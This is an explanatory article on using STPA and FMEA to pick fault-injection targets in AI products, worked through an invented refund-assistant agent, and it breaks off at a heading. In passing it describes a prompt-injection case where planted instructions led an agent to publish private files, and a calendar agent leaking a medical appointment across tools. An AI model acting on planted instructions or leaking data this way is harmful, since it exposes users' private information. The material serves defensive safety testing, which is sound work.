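# Using STPA and FMEA to decide where to inject faults in AI products

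## Why fault injection needs a way to choose its targets

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a running system or a simulation of one and recording what happens. Engineers inject faults because the failures they most need to understand rarely happen when they can observe them. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) notes that a dependable system can go years between failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between AI agents, points out that many faults also depend on exact timing or are unsafe to wait for in a live service.

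The earliest fault injectors corrupted the state of processors and memory to imitate hardware faults. Software engineers then applied the idea to distributed systems. Gremlin, for example, disturbs the messages between the small programs that make up a large online service, and "chaos engineering" injects controlled faults into systems that customers are using. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes software fault injection as a way to anticipate the worst cases that faulty software can cause. Researchers now apply fault injection to LLM agents, which are large language models that plan steps and act by calling tools.

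An AI product built from several models, tools and data stores can fail in far more ways than a team can test, so the team has to choose which faults to inject. Two safety engineering methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), give the team a reasoned way to choose.

### An example product and the basic terms

A refund assistant for an online shop will serve as an example. The product and its figures are invented. A customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged. A small model, the input classifier, sorts the message and passes refund requests to an LLM agent. The agent searches the shop's policy documents for the relevant rule, looks up the order in a database, and reads its memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations with the customer. It then proposes a refund. A separate checking model compares the proposal with the policy and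 the order, and a person must approve any refund above $200. The agent then sends the payment tool a command to move the money, and the agent writes a note to memory.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that users or other components see. Suppose a bug in the order database's lookup code makes it fetch the date an order record last changed instead of the delivery date. The bug is the fault, and the wrong date in the lookup's working data is the error. The failure occurs when the database returns that date to the agent.

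The database's failure is a new, external fault for the agent. The agent's context contains a wrong date, so the agent treats an order from last spring as if it were still within the 30-day return window and proposes a refund that the shop doesn't owe. If the proposal passes every check, the assistant is in a hazard, which is a state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, in this case money paid wrongly. If an accountant happens to stop the transfer in time, the hazard ends without a loss.

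A failure in one component acts as a fault for the next. A tester can therefore see how the agent copes with a broken database by altering the database's reply before it reaches the agent, without planting a bug in the database. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test workbench for agents, does this by sitting between the agent and its tools and changing what the tool calls return.

Engineers often call a failure "silent" when it raises no error, alert or other immediate sign. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure "unsignaled" and use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers nothing at all. The everyday sense is more useful for AI products, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

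An injection target combines a location, a fault type and a trigger (the condition or moment at which the fault starts). For the refund assistant, one target would be a delivery date 60 days too late (fault type) in the order database's reply (location) to the first lookup after the customer mentions damage (trigger). Current tools already allow this precision. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) applies its rules at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and a rule can limit a fault to one agent or one phase of the work. For example, a tester can delay only the planning agent's model call.

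Choosing a target also means choosing how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs them; transient faults, which soon clear by themselves; and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts.

### Activated and masked faults

A fault that a tester sets up may never take effect. If a tester corrupts the message that asks a person to approve a refund, but the customer wants only $40 back and a refund that small needs no approval, the assistant never sends the message. A fault is activated only when its trigger is met and it changes something in the run. Iannillo and colleagues set up faults in 450 runs, and in 55 of them no fault was activated, in at least 17 cases because the agent answered without calling a tool. Excluding those 55 runs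 raised the measured drop in task quality from 60 to 67 percent, so counting runs with no activated fault makes a product look sturdier than it is.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into the tool replies of agents doing simulated retail and airline customer service, and 1,189 of 1,191 faults took effect. Iannillo and colleagues probably wasted more faults because they drew them at random from a profile of reported incidents, while *SSCBench* tied each fault to a particular record that the task concerned.

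Even an activated fault may do no visible harm, because something masks it. Avižienis and colleagues trace this to the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may contain deliberate redundancy, like the checking model, or unplanned redundancy, such as an order total that happens to appear in two records. The system may also behave in a way that never uses the corrupted part of its state, or that overwrites it before it does harm. A wrong parcel weight doesn't matter if no refund rule depends on weight, and a wrong delivery date does no damage if the agent looks the order up again before acting and gets the right date.

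With LLM agents, masking is hard to predict from the design alone. He and colleagues injected one fault that changed the category of a customer's payment method but left a contradicting payment identifier in the same reply. Agents relied on the wrong category in 89 of 150 runs. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip earlier, although the outbound flight in the same reply showed that the new date was wrong. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. Both replies contained the evidence needed to catch the fault, but only the first fault was ever masked. In a third experiment, the fault corrupted the option chosen for an item in an order, such as a product variant, and in 5 of 96 runs the agent never used that information.

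Small details of a tool's interface can also affect whether agents rely on a false report. He et al. also made an airline tool report a successful change to a reservation while changing nothing. Agents relied on the false report in all 115 matched runs when the interface had no cue to read the reservation back, and in 76 of 115 when it did. The refund assistant would face the same problem if a payment tool reported a refund as paid when no money had moved, and whether anyone noticed could depend on a single line in the tool's reply.

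A masked fault is therefore weak evidence of safety. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual loss of the redundancy that does the masking. For example, a checking model that has stopped working will go unnoticed in any run where the agent's proposals are correct.

### The size of the fault space

Benso and Di Carlo describe a fault by its model (what is wrong), its location and its injection time. With M possible models, L locations and T times, the fault space holds M × L × T faults. They add that engineers often treat this number as infinite, since time alone can be cut as finely as one likes. A deliberately coarse count for the refund assistant, with fault types and durations borrowed from Iannillo and colleagues, looks like this:

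| Dimension | Count (illustrative) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | 12 | Customer's message; classifier's label; policy search; order lookup; memory read; memory write; proposal to the checking model; its verdict; request to the approver; the approver's decision; payment command; payment reply |
| Fault types | 6 | Small slip in the content; plausible but wrong content; content of the wrong type; error message; late reply; no reply |
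| Persistence patterns | 3 | Permanent; transient; intermittent |
| Moments | 10 | Ten steps of a typical refund case |

Multiplying these gives 12 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 2,160 single faults. An LLM agent can act differently on the same input, so one run per fault provides little information. Running each fault 30 times would require 64,800 runs, or 45 days of nonstop testing at one minute per run.

Even that count is too low. The table lists "plausible but wrong content" as one entry, but a delivery date can be wrong by a day or by a year, and only some of those errors move an order across the 30-day cutoff. The count also assumes one customer with one complaint.

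Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several faults that existed at once. In the refund assistant, a wrong delivery date and a failed checking model may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together. The 2,160 single faults form 2,160 × 2,159 / 2 = 2,331,720 pairs. Fewer than one percent of these put two faults at the same interface at the same moment, where they might exclude each other. Running the rest 30 times each, at a minute per run, would take more than 130 years.

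Random sampling is the right way to choose fault injection targets for some purposes, but not all. Benso and Di Carlo hold that a team needs random selection to rate how a system behaves under faults, because only a random sample supports a statistical estimate. Even then, they caution against selecting every location with equal probability, since that gives a part that runs once the same weight as one that runs constantly. They consider tailored, focused test cases mandatory for revealing design flaws.

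Suppose 20 of the 2,160 single faults can lead to a wrongful payment. A random sample of 100 faults will contain about one of them on average, and will miss all 20 about 39 percent of the time.

The other common habit is to inject whatever faults are easiest to inject. Benso and Di Carlo complain that the available tool often determines the fault model. Their example is the single bit flip, which researchers favour partly because they only have to intervene once and can then let the system run.

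Injecting only error messages and timeouts would make most agent products look more reliable than they are. *AgentCheck* groups twelve fault types into three families: tool execution, data quality and security. Five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests with tool-execution faults but fewer than half with data-quality faults. A team that injected only tool-execution faults would have missed most of the failures.

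### Where FMEA and STPA come from

In an FMEA, the analyst takes the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, one at a time and asks how each could fail and what that failure would do to the whole. The method came out of American military reliability work in the 1940s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949, when the US military published a procedure, but notes that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to an extended version that also ranks failures, credits NASA instead. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced military standards from 1974 and 1977. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists FMEA among the basic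 tools for safety-critical systems.

STPA is younger and was developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It is based on system theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War for systems too complex to understand one part at a time, such as missile and early-warning systems. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and no part has it alone. Safety then depends on control, in which a person or program gives commands and receives feedback on their effects. The analyst asks how that control could let the system enter a hazardous state.

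FMEA starts from parts that fail, while STPA also covers parts that work as specified but combine to create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The software took the signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements, so a search for broken parts would have found none.

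In an AI product, it is hard even to tell whether a component has failed or worked as specified. The National Academies point out that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of the written specification a conventional component has. An input classifier that mislabels two messages in a hundred may be performing as well as its developers expected. An FMEA team can still list mislabelling as a failure, but it has to decide for itself what the classifier was supposed to do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) studies both STPA and FMEA for machine learning and regards them as complementary.

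STPA and FMEA can lead a tester to inject different faults. Suppose the payment tool promises a reply within 60 seconds, and the agent, following its own instructions, sends the refund command again after 30. If the reply takes 40 seconds, both the tool and the agent have met their specifications, but the customer may receive the refund twice. An FMEA team might find this if someone thought to count a 40-second reply as a failure. An STPA team would look directly for a command that is safe once but hazardous when repeated. The resulting injection target is a 40-second delay on the payment tool's reply, starting at the first refund command. A tester who only imitated broken components would have no reason to try it.

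## Drawing the product as a control structure

An STPA team first names losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In later steps, the team works through the diagram arrow by arrow, so it will probably never inject a fault into a part of the product that it left out.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas start with the system's stakeholders. The analyst asks what each stakeholder values and defines a loss for each value. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent's user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so a late update is also a loss.

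The same questions give the refund assistant three losses:

- L1: The shop pays money it doesn't owe.
- L2: A customer doesn't get money that the shop owes.
- L3: A customer's private data reaches someone who shouldn't see it.

Each hazard should describe the whole system, and it should be something the designers can act on. Leveson and Thomas suggest stopping at about seven to ten. They also keep the word "unsafe" out of the wording, because it leaves the dangerous condition undefined. Four hazards are enough here:

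| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H1: The assistant has cleared a refund that the shop doesn't owe | L1 |
| H2: The assistant has refused, or left unpaid, a refund that the shop owes | L2 |
| H3: The assistant's record of a refund differs from what the shop paid | L1, L2 |
| H4: The assistant has put one customer's personal data into another customer's conversation | L3 |

H3 does no harm while nobody relies on the record. But if the customer writes again, the agent may pay a second time or refuse a refund the customer never received.

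"The order database returns a wrong delivery date" isn't in the table because it is a possible cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list causes as hazards tend to overlook other causes later. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) lists some causes as hazards in its analysis of a tool at the Aerospace Corporation that uses two language models to find shared risks in managers' weekly reports. They include malware hidden in an open-source model and flawed model logic, which are both causes inside a component.

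Testers have their own reason to keep causes out of hazard definitions. After each run, someone must judge whether the injected fault led to a hazard, using a criterion that works for every fault. For H1, the tester can compare the refund with the true order record. If a wrong date in the database's reply were itself a hazard, every run with that fault would count as hazardous, even when the checking model caught the error.

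The team also needs a system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts the designers have some control over. The shop can't control whether a customer lies or how fast a bank works, so customers and banks are outside the boundary.

### The refund assistant's diagram

The basic unit of the diagram is a loop in which a controller sends control actions (commands) to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a decision procedure, which Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the process. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. Other information runs sideways.

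A team can often find these parts in documents it already has. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, participants read a primer for engineers who handle software outages. They look for the controlled process, controller, control actions and feedback, and draw them.

Feedback is the part that teams most easily forget. Leveson and Thomas derive it from each controller's responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The refund assistant's checking model has to reject refunds that the policy doesn't allow, so it needs the order record and the policy text. It fetches both itself. If the agent supplied them, the model would be checking the agent's proposal against the agent's own account of the facts.

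The whole structure has four controllers:

| Controller | What it sends | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refund team | Settings: the agent's instructions, the policy documents and the approval limit | Weekly report of refunds |
| Approver | Decision on a refund above $200 | Agent's request for approval |
| Checking model | Verdict on a proposal | Agent's proposal; order record; policy text |
| LLM agent | Payment command; note to memory; reply to the customer | Customer's message; classifier's label; order record; policy text; notes from memory; payment tool's reply |

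In the diagram, the refund team is at the top. The approver and the checking model are side by side below it, since neither controls the other. The agent is below them, and the payment tool and the memory are at the bottom as the processes it controls. The customer, the input classifier, the order database and the policy documents are at the side and supply information.

The table already shows a weakness. The approver is supposed to reject large refunds that the shop doesn't owe, but sees only what the agent writes. If the agent has the wrong delivery date, the approver reads the same wrong date. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose such a flaw.

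To decide who controls whom, Leveson and Thomas look for authority and for decisions made in pursuit of a goal. Being able to trigger a response isn't enough. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but doesn't control it. Similarly, the customer's message starts the refund assistant, but the customer has no authority over it.

### Where to put the models, the person and the supplier

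An AI model can be a controller, a controlled process or both. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a model that warns doctors of sepsis in preterm infants. The model controls part of the doctors' work if the hospital obliges them to act on the warning, but only provides feedback if they may ignore it. The refund assistant's LLM agent is both a controller and a controlled process, because it controls the payment tool and is controlled by the checking model. A team that drew it only as a controlled process would not examine the agent's own commands.

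The control structure should show safeguards as controllers too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to software that uses LLMs to carry out STPA. The controllers in its analysis include the LLM, the code that validates the LLM's output, the component that compares answers from several models, the gate that holds back faulty reports, and the engineer on call. Including the safeguards made it possible to find hazards in them. For example, the comparison component could report total disagreement because two models had given the same items different identifiers, and someone could email a report while validation errors were still open.

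An LLM agent's process model is hard to define precisely. Part of it is the text in the agent's context, which consists of its prompt, the conversation, the retrieved policy, the tool replies and the notes from memory. The rest is what the model learned in training. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose the architecture and the training data but don't control what the model learns from them. The text is more useful for fault injection because a tester can read and change it.

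The same text can also change how the agent makes decisions. Leveson and Thomas separate the process model from the control algorithm, but an LLM agent receives facts and instructions in one context. A policy document containing "always refund in full" might change the agent's decision procedure as well as its model of the policy. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. It makes sense to draw a separate arrow for each source of text, so that a tester can corrupt one source and leave the others correct.

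Memory should have its own box because its contents outlast the conversation. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) study systems that change their own behaviour while running. They treat a store of knowledge used by several controllers as a shared process model. In the refund assistant, only the agent reads the memory. If the agent and the checking model both read it, one false note could mislead both.

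The approver's position in the diagram depends on when they act. Someone who can stop a payment belongs above the agent, while someone who reviews a sample of last week's payments belongs with the refund team because they can only influence later payments. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests become used to them. The diagram doesn't show how carefully a person decides, so the team should note the approver's workload next to the box.

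Training belongs in the diagram if the team can act on what it finds there. Suppose the shop trained the input classifier itself but rents the LLM from a supplier. Training the classifier is then a separate loop, in which developers choose labelled examples and get test results back. A tester could inject wrong labels into it. The number of loops grows quickly. Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures for their two-model tool, some of which covered training and tuning. From these they derived 69 scenarios that explain unsafe commands, and another 86 in which a command wasn't carried out properly or the problem was in the controlled process.

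For the rented LLM, a single arrow for the model version is enough, because drawing the supplier's training would add arrows that nobody at the shop could observe or corrupt. A tester can corrupt the version arrow by swapping in another version. The shop depends on which version the supplier serves, and one hazard that Tetteh and colleagues found was that two results could be silently attributed to different model versions.

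### Published adaptations for AI

PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon propose, changes the diagram least. They tried STPA on three cases: the sepsis warning, which uses linear regression; an insulin system that uses reinforcement learning; and transformers that generate storyboards. They diagrammed each case with three different system boundaries, making nine diagrams in all, and the standard concepts needed few changes.

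PHASE mainly adds guidance on what to include in the analysis. Teams and datasets appear in the diagrams alongside software, and the losses cover poor performance and social harms as well as injury and damage. For the refund assistant, a team might ask whether customers who write poor English are refused more often. The storyboard case also revealed a missing feedback loop between the data scientists and the analyst who set safety requirements for their data.

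An analysis this broad takes time. The storyboard case alone involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that PHASE requires expertise, and that drawing every relationship as command and feedback leaves out relationships such as shared decisions. None of their cases involved an AI agent. They also did the analyses themselves, so the study is better evidence that STPA's concepts fit AI systems than that a product team would find more hazards by using PHASE.

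DeepSTPA grew out of a survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which narrowed 144 search results to 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none modelled the inside of a component. DeepSTPA therefore adds loops to the diagram for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and splits the model into its layers.

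Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning. In the development loops, they found an incomplete reward function, where a developer had left out some of what the system should learn to achieve. A conventional diagram of the running car would not show that mistake. Inside the network, they identified a layer that could sample its input too coarsely and pass on too little information. They list this as an unsafe control action, but it fits Leveson and Thomas's idea of control badly because a layer doesn't make purposeful decisions. It would make more sense to list the coarse sampling as a cause of a bad braking command.

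*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes similar extensions for end-to-end driving, in which developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving commands together. Kou and colleagues object that ordinary STPA represents such a system as one black-box controller. Their diagram covers five stages, from information gathering to deployment, and divides the model into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They applied the method to a highway driving function, and the paper lists 14 unsafe control actions, 11 of them from stages before deployment. One was a failure to include complex weaving traffic at motorway ramps in the training scenarios. They chose the 14 to illustrate what UniSTPA adds, so the proportion from before deployment doesn't show how much ordinary STPA misses.

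The published cost ratings are little help in budgeting. Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of ordinary STPA as low and of DeepSTPA as high. Kou and colleagues rate them as high for both ordinary STPA and UniSTPA. Neither team reports how many hours the work took, and each was rating its own method.

For the refund assistant, the classifier's development loops are worth drawing because the shop controls the training data. Drawing the layers inside the rented LLM would add work but no injection targets, because the shop can't access them.

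### From arrows to places to inject

Each arrow in the finished diagram is an interface that a tester could corrupt. The table of controllers lists 17 of these interfaces, and the supplier's model version is the 18th. The rough list in the previous section had only 12. It left out the checking model's own order lookup and policy search, the agent's reply to the customer, the refund team's settings and the weekly report. Omitting the reply to the customer was serious because H4 could occur there.

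Each arrow represents information, which may pass through several pieces of equipment. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a remotely piloted aircraft, one flight command may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite. A single arrow is enough at first, but before injecting a fault, the tester has to expand it and decide where along the path to inject the fault. The payment command, for instance, might wait in a queue where it could get lost or duplicated.

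With the same illustrative fault types, persistence patterns and moments as before, each interface has 6 × 3 × 10 = 180 possible single faults. The diagram has eighteen interfaces, so drawing it increases the total from 2,160 to 3,240. The team starts to narrow the fault space only when it asks which commands could lead to a hazard.

Mislabeling an arrow does little damage. If the team draws the checking model's verdict as feedback when it is really a command, the team won't consider a missing verdict when it looks for unsafe control actions. But Leveson and Thomas point out that the same problem comes up in the next step, when analysts examine missing and delayed feedback.

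Leaving an arrow out is far worse. If the team omits the arrow for notes the agent writes to memory, nobody will ask when a note would be dangerous, write a scenario to explain a false one, or inject one, so all 180 faults will be missing from the plan. The results would then contain no failures caused by false notes, and a reader could mistake that for evidence that the memory is robust. Hazard coverage, the share of activated faults that lead to a hazard, wouldn't reveal the gap, because it counts only injected faults.

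Sometimes an arrow is missing from a correct diagram because the product lacks that connection. For example, the approver can't see the order record. The tester has no connection to corrupt there, but can put a wrong delivery date into the agent's order lookup for a $300 refund and see whether the approver lets the refund through.

### Agents that choose their tools and partners

A team can draw a fixed diagram only if it knows the parts in advance. Doshi and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to add tools that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Some people expect agents to discover tools for themselves.

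If the refund agent could search a public directory for a parcel-tracking tool, it might pick one that didn't exist when the team drew the diagram. A partner agent is even harder to diagram because it may have authority of its own. For example, an outside seller's agent that can approve refunds on the seller's goods would be a new controller, and the team would have to redraw the hierarchy.

Diemert and Weber classify run-time changes by how much designers can settle beforehand. If the agent picks from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions, the team can draw and test each one in advance. If an option's safety depends on the circumstances, the system has to check those circumstances before using it. If the designers can't list the options, or can't show that they are safe, as with tools from a public directory, the system has to assess them while it runs.

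Even a complete set of arrows doesn't show the order in which an agent will use them. With five tools, an agent can make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sequences of three calls. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with only three tools, which list events, update an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works as intended, but the agent leaks private information by carrying it from one tool to another.

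The 2026 paper *Unsafe at any AUC* treats this kind of gap as permanent. It says that a model built on STPA's underlying theory will only ever represent part of a system, and it leaves open how useful the theory will be for AI. A team can still draw a placeholder for "tool chosen at run time". Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. A tester could use those labels to build a stand-in for each kind of tool, such as an untrusted one that returns text, and corrupt its replies. The team can also log which tools and partners the agent uses, and add an arrow for any that are missing from the diagram.

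## From unsafe control actions to candidate faults with STPA

After drawing the control structure, an STPA team goes through every command in it and identifies the contexts in which giving or not giving that command would lead to a hazard. The last step is to work out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions. Testers can use the contexts as test cases and many of the causes as faults to inject.

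### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller can fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it shouldn't, or give it too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the command lasts for some time, the controller can also stop it too soon or continue it too long. They hold that there are no other categories, although one category can contain several cases. For example, a payment command includes an amount, so the agent can be right to pay but pay too much.

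The table applies this to two of the refund assistant's commands. Each entry is a context in which the command, or its absence, leads to a hazard. H1 is a refund the shop doesn't owe, and H2 is one it owes but hasn't paid.

| | Agent issues a refund | Approver approves a refund above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The order is valid and unrefunded (H2) | The shop owes the refund (H2) |
| Given | The order isn't valid (H1); the shop has already refunded it (H1); the amount is too high (H1); the amount is too low (H2) | The shop doesn't owe the refund (H1) |
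| Wrong time or order | The checking model hasn't returned its verdict yet (H1) | The agent has already paid the same claim under a newer request (H1) |
| Wrong duration | Doesn't apply, since the command is a single event | The approval stays open after the amount owed has fallen (H1) |

Duration matters for approvals if the shop built them to stay open until the agent uses them. The customer might meanwhile decide to keep one of two damaged items, and the agent would still pay for both. The team could instead treat "withdraw approval" as a separate command, which in this case comes too late. Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brakes to show that the analysis finds the same problems either way.

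The checking model should stop the agent from paying for an invalid order, but that payment stays in the table of unsafe control actions. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts can't drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists. The safeguard might fail when it is needed.

A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard, as in "The agent sends the payment command when the order is not valid [H1]." The context must describe the actual conditions. Writing "when the agent wrongly thinks the order is valid" would be a mistake, because Leveson and Thomas treat a wrong belief as a cause, which belongs in the next step. The tester therefore first sets up an order that really is invalid, then injects a fault that might make the agent pay anyway.

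### A context table for the payment command

Several conditions can apply to a refund at once, so a team that lists contexts from memory may miss some combinations. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes a more systematic tool, the context table. Each column is a variable in the controller's process model, and each row is one combination of values. For each row, the analyst judges whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous. Researchers have used such a table to decide when to inject faults into openpilot, a driver-assistance system.

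In the table below, an order is valid if the shop's policy allows a refund on the true facts. The last column gives the order the tester sets up and what the injected fault should make the agent believe.

| Order valid? | Already refunded? | Command given? | Result | Condition for injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Safe | |
| Yes | No | No | H2 | Recent, damaged, unrefunded order; make it look too old or already refunded |
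| Yes | Yes | Yes | H1 | Recent order refunded last week; hide the refund |
| Yes | Yes | No | Safe | |
| No | No | Yes | H1 | Order delivered 75 days ago; make it look recent |
| No | No | No | Safe | |
| No | Yes | Yes | H1 | Old order that the shop refunded as a favour; make it look recent and hide the refund |
| No | Yes | No | Safe | |

The agent should pay a refund only if the order is valid and has not already been refunded. To cause a wrongful payment through a false belief, a fault has to make the agent believe that both conditions hold. One false belief is enough if only one condition fails. If both fail, the tester needs two faults or a single fault that creates both false beliefs, such as a lookup that returns the customer's other order. A wrongful refusal is easier to cause, because the agent only has to believe wrongly that one condition fails.

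The context also limits which orders are worth using. Suppose the tester moves the delivery date 60 days later. An order delivered less than 30 days ago was valid anyway, and one delivered more than 90 days ago still looks too old. For an order delivered between 30 and 60 days ago, the altered date is in the future, and the agent may notice. That leaves orders delivered 60 to 90 days ago. If the tester picked orders evenly from the past year, about one in twelve would fall in that range.

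A context table can reveal only combinations of the variables and values that the team included. In the earlier example of a double payment, the agent repeated its command before the payment tool had replied to the first one. At that moment, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Already refunded?". If the team adds "payment in progress" as a third value for that variable, the table grows to 12 rows, and the rows for a command given during a payment show the hazard.

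Petzold and von Hanxleden turn hazardous rows into formulas that a program can check. For a command that is unsafe when given, the formula is G(context → ¬command), where G means "at every step", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A program checking this formula against the log of a test run would flag any step at which the agent sent the payment command for an invalid order, giving the tester an automatic verdict on the run.

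A missing command is harder to define. Petzold and von Hanxleden say this could mean that the controller must give the command at every step while the context holds, or at least once before the context ends. Only "at least once" makes sense for refunds, because the agent spends several steps reading the order and waiting for the checking model. Petzold and von Hanxleden's formula for late commands requires the command as soon as the context begins, so the shop would have to change that too. A more realistic rule might allow the agent two days.

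### Loss scenarios for a refund the agent withholds

A loss scenario explains how a hazard could come about. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts loss scenarios into four classes by where control goes wrong: in the controller's decision, in the information that reaches it, on the path that carries its command, or in the controlled process. In each class, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. The classes suit fault injection because each corresponds to a different place in the control loop.

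Thomas, who developed the procedure, reports that in every project that used it, it uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Thomas adds that the extra rules take longer to teach, but the individual questions can be quick to answer. In one project, experts needed less than 15 minutes to suggest why a controller might make an unsafe decision despite having correct information.

If the agent doesn't refund a valid order that hasn't already been refunded, nothing in the refund assistant's control structure would catch the error. The checking model and the approver see only proposed refunds, so neither reviews the cases the agent turns down.

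**Wrong feedback** can lead the agent to conclude that the return window has closed when it is still open. Suppose the parcel arrived 10 days ago, but the order lookup returns a date 60 days earlier. A bug in the database could cause this. So could a courier who records a delivery when the parcel reaches a pickup point, if the customer collects it weeks later. Altering the date in the reply tests the agent against both causes, but the tester still needs to know the cause to choose how long the fault should last. A bug might corrupt every lookup, while an outdated copy of the record might be updated before the next one.

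The agent can act on a **stale process model**. Suppose it refunded a customer last week and wrote "refund paid" to memory, but the customer's bank then returned the money because the card account had closed. When the customer writes again, the agent reads its note and refuses to issue another refund. The note was true when the agent wrote it, and every component did its job, but the control structure has no feedback arrow to the agent for returned payments. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw like this one, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command succeeded, especially when it gets no feedback on the result.

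The agent may wrongly refuse a refund because its decision rule is flawed. Suppose the policy allows 30 days from delivery, but the refund team's instructions tell the agent to count from dispatch. If a parcel was dispatched 34 days ago and delivered 25 days ago, the policy still allows a refund, but the agent refuses it. Rules can also change between runs, which was one of the hazards that Tetteh and colleagues found in their LLM-assisted analysis tool. A tester can imitate this by changing the agent's instructions between two otherwise identical conversations.

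**A command not carried out.** The agent decides correctly and sends the payment command, but the customer gets no money. The queue between the agent and the payment tool might acknowledge the command and then lose it. Or the payment tool might reply "accepted" but hold the payment because the shop has reached its daily refund limit, as its designers intended. In both cases the agent may write "refund paid" to memory, which makes the shop's record wrong as well (H3).

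| Loss scenario | Where control goes wrong | What the tester does | Component failure to inject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date | Information | Moves the date back 60 days in the order database's reply, at the first lookup after the customer mentions damage | Yes |
| Outdated note about a returned payment | Information | Puts a "refund paid" note in memory and marks the payment as returned in the test bank account | No |
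| Instructions that count from dispatch | Decision | Chooses an order that is more than 30 days from dispatch but less than 30 from delivery | No |
| Lost payment command | Command path | Acknowledges the agent's first payment command, then drops it before it reaches the payment tool | Yes |
| Payment held at the daily limit | Controlled process | Uses up the limit before the agent sends its payment command | No |

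In three of the five scenarios, no component fails. The tester can still reproduce them by setting up the right order, account or limit, but not with a fault injector that only corrupts messages.

The two commands in the first table have ten unsafe control actions. Applying Thomas's four classes to each action gives 40 questions, or 80 if the team asks separately about failures and other causes. The full diagram had 3,240 possible single faults. The real reduction is smaller, because one question can produce several candidate faults and the assistant has other commands to analyse. But the team now has a reason for each fault it considers.

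To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask, for each scenario, how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the information or command. For the refund assistant, a customer might attach a forged courier notice with a recent delivery date. The tester would then put the fault in the customer's message and leave the order database unchanged.

### What STPA has produced for language models

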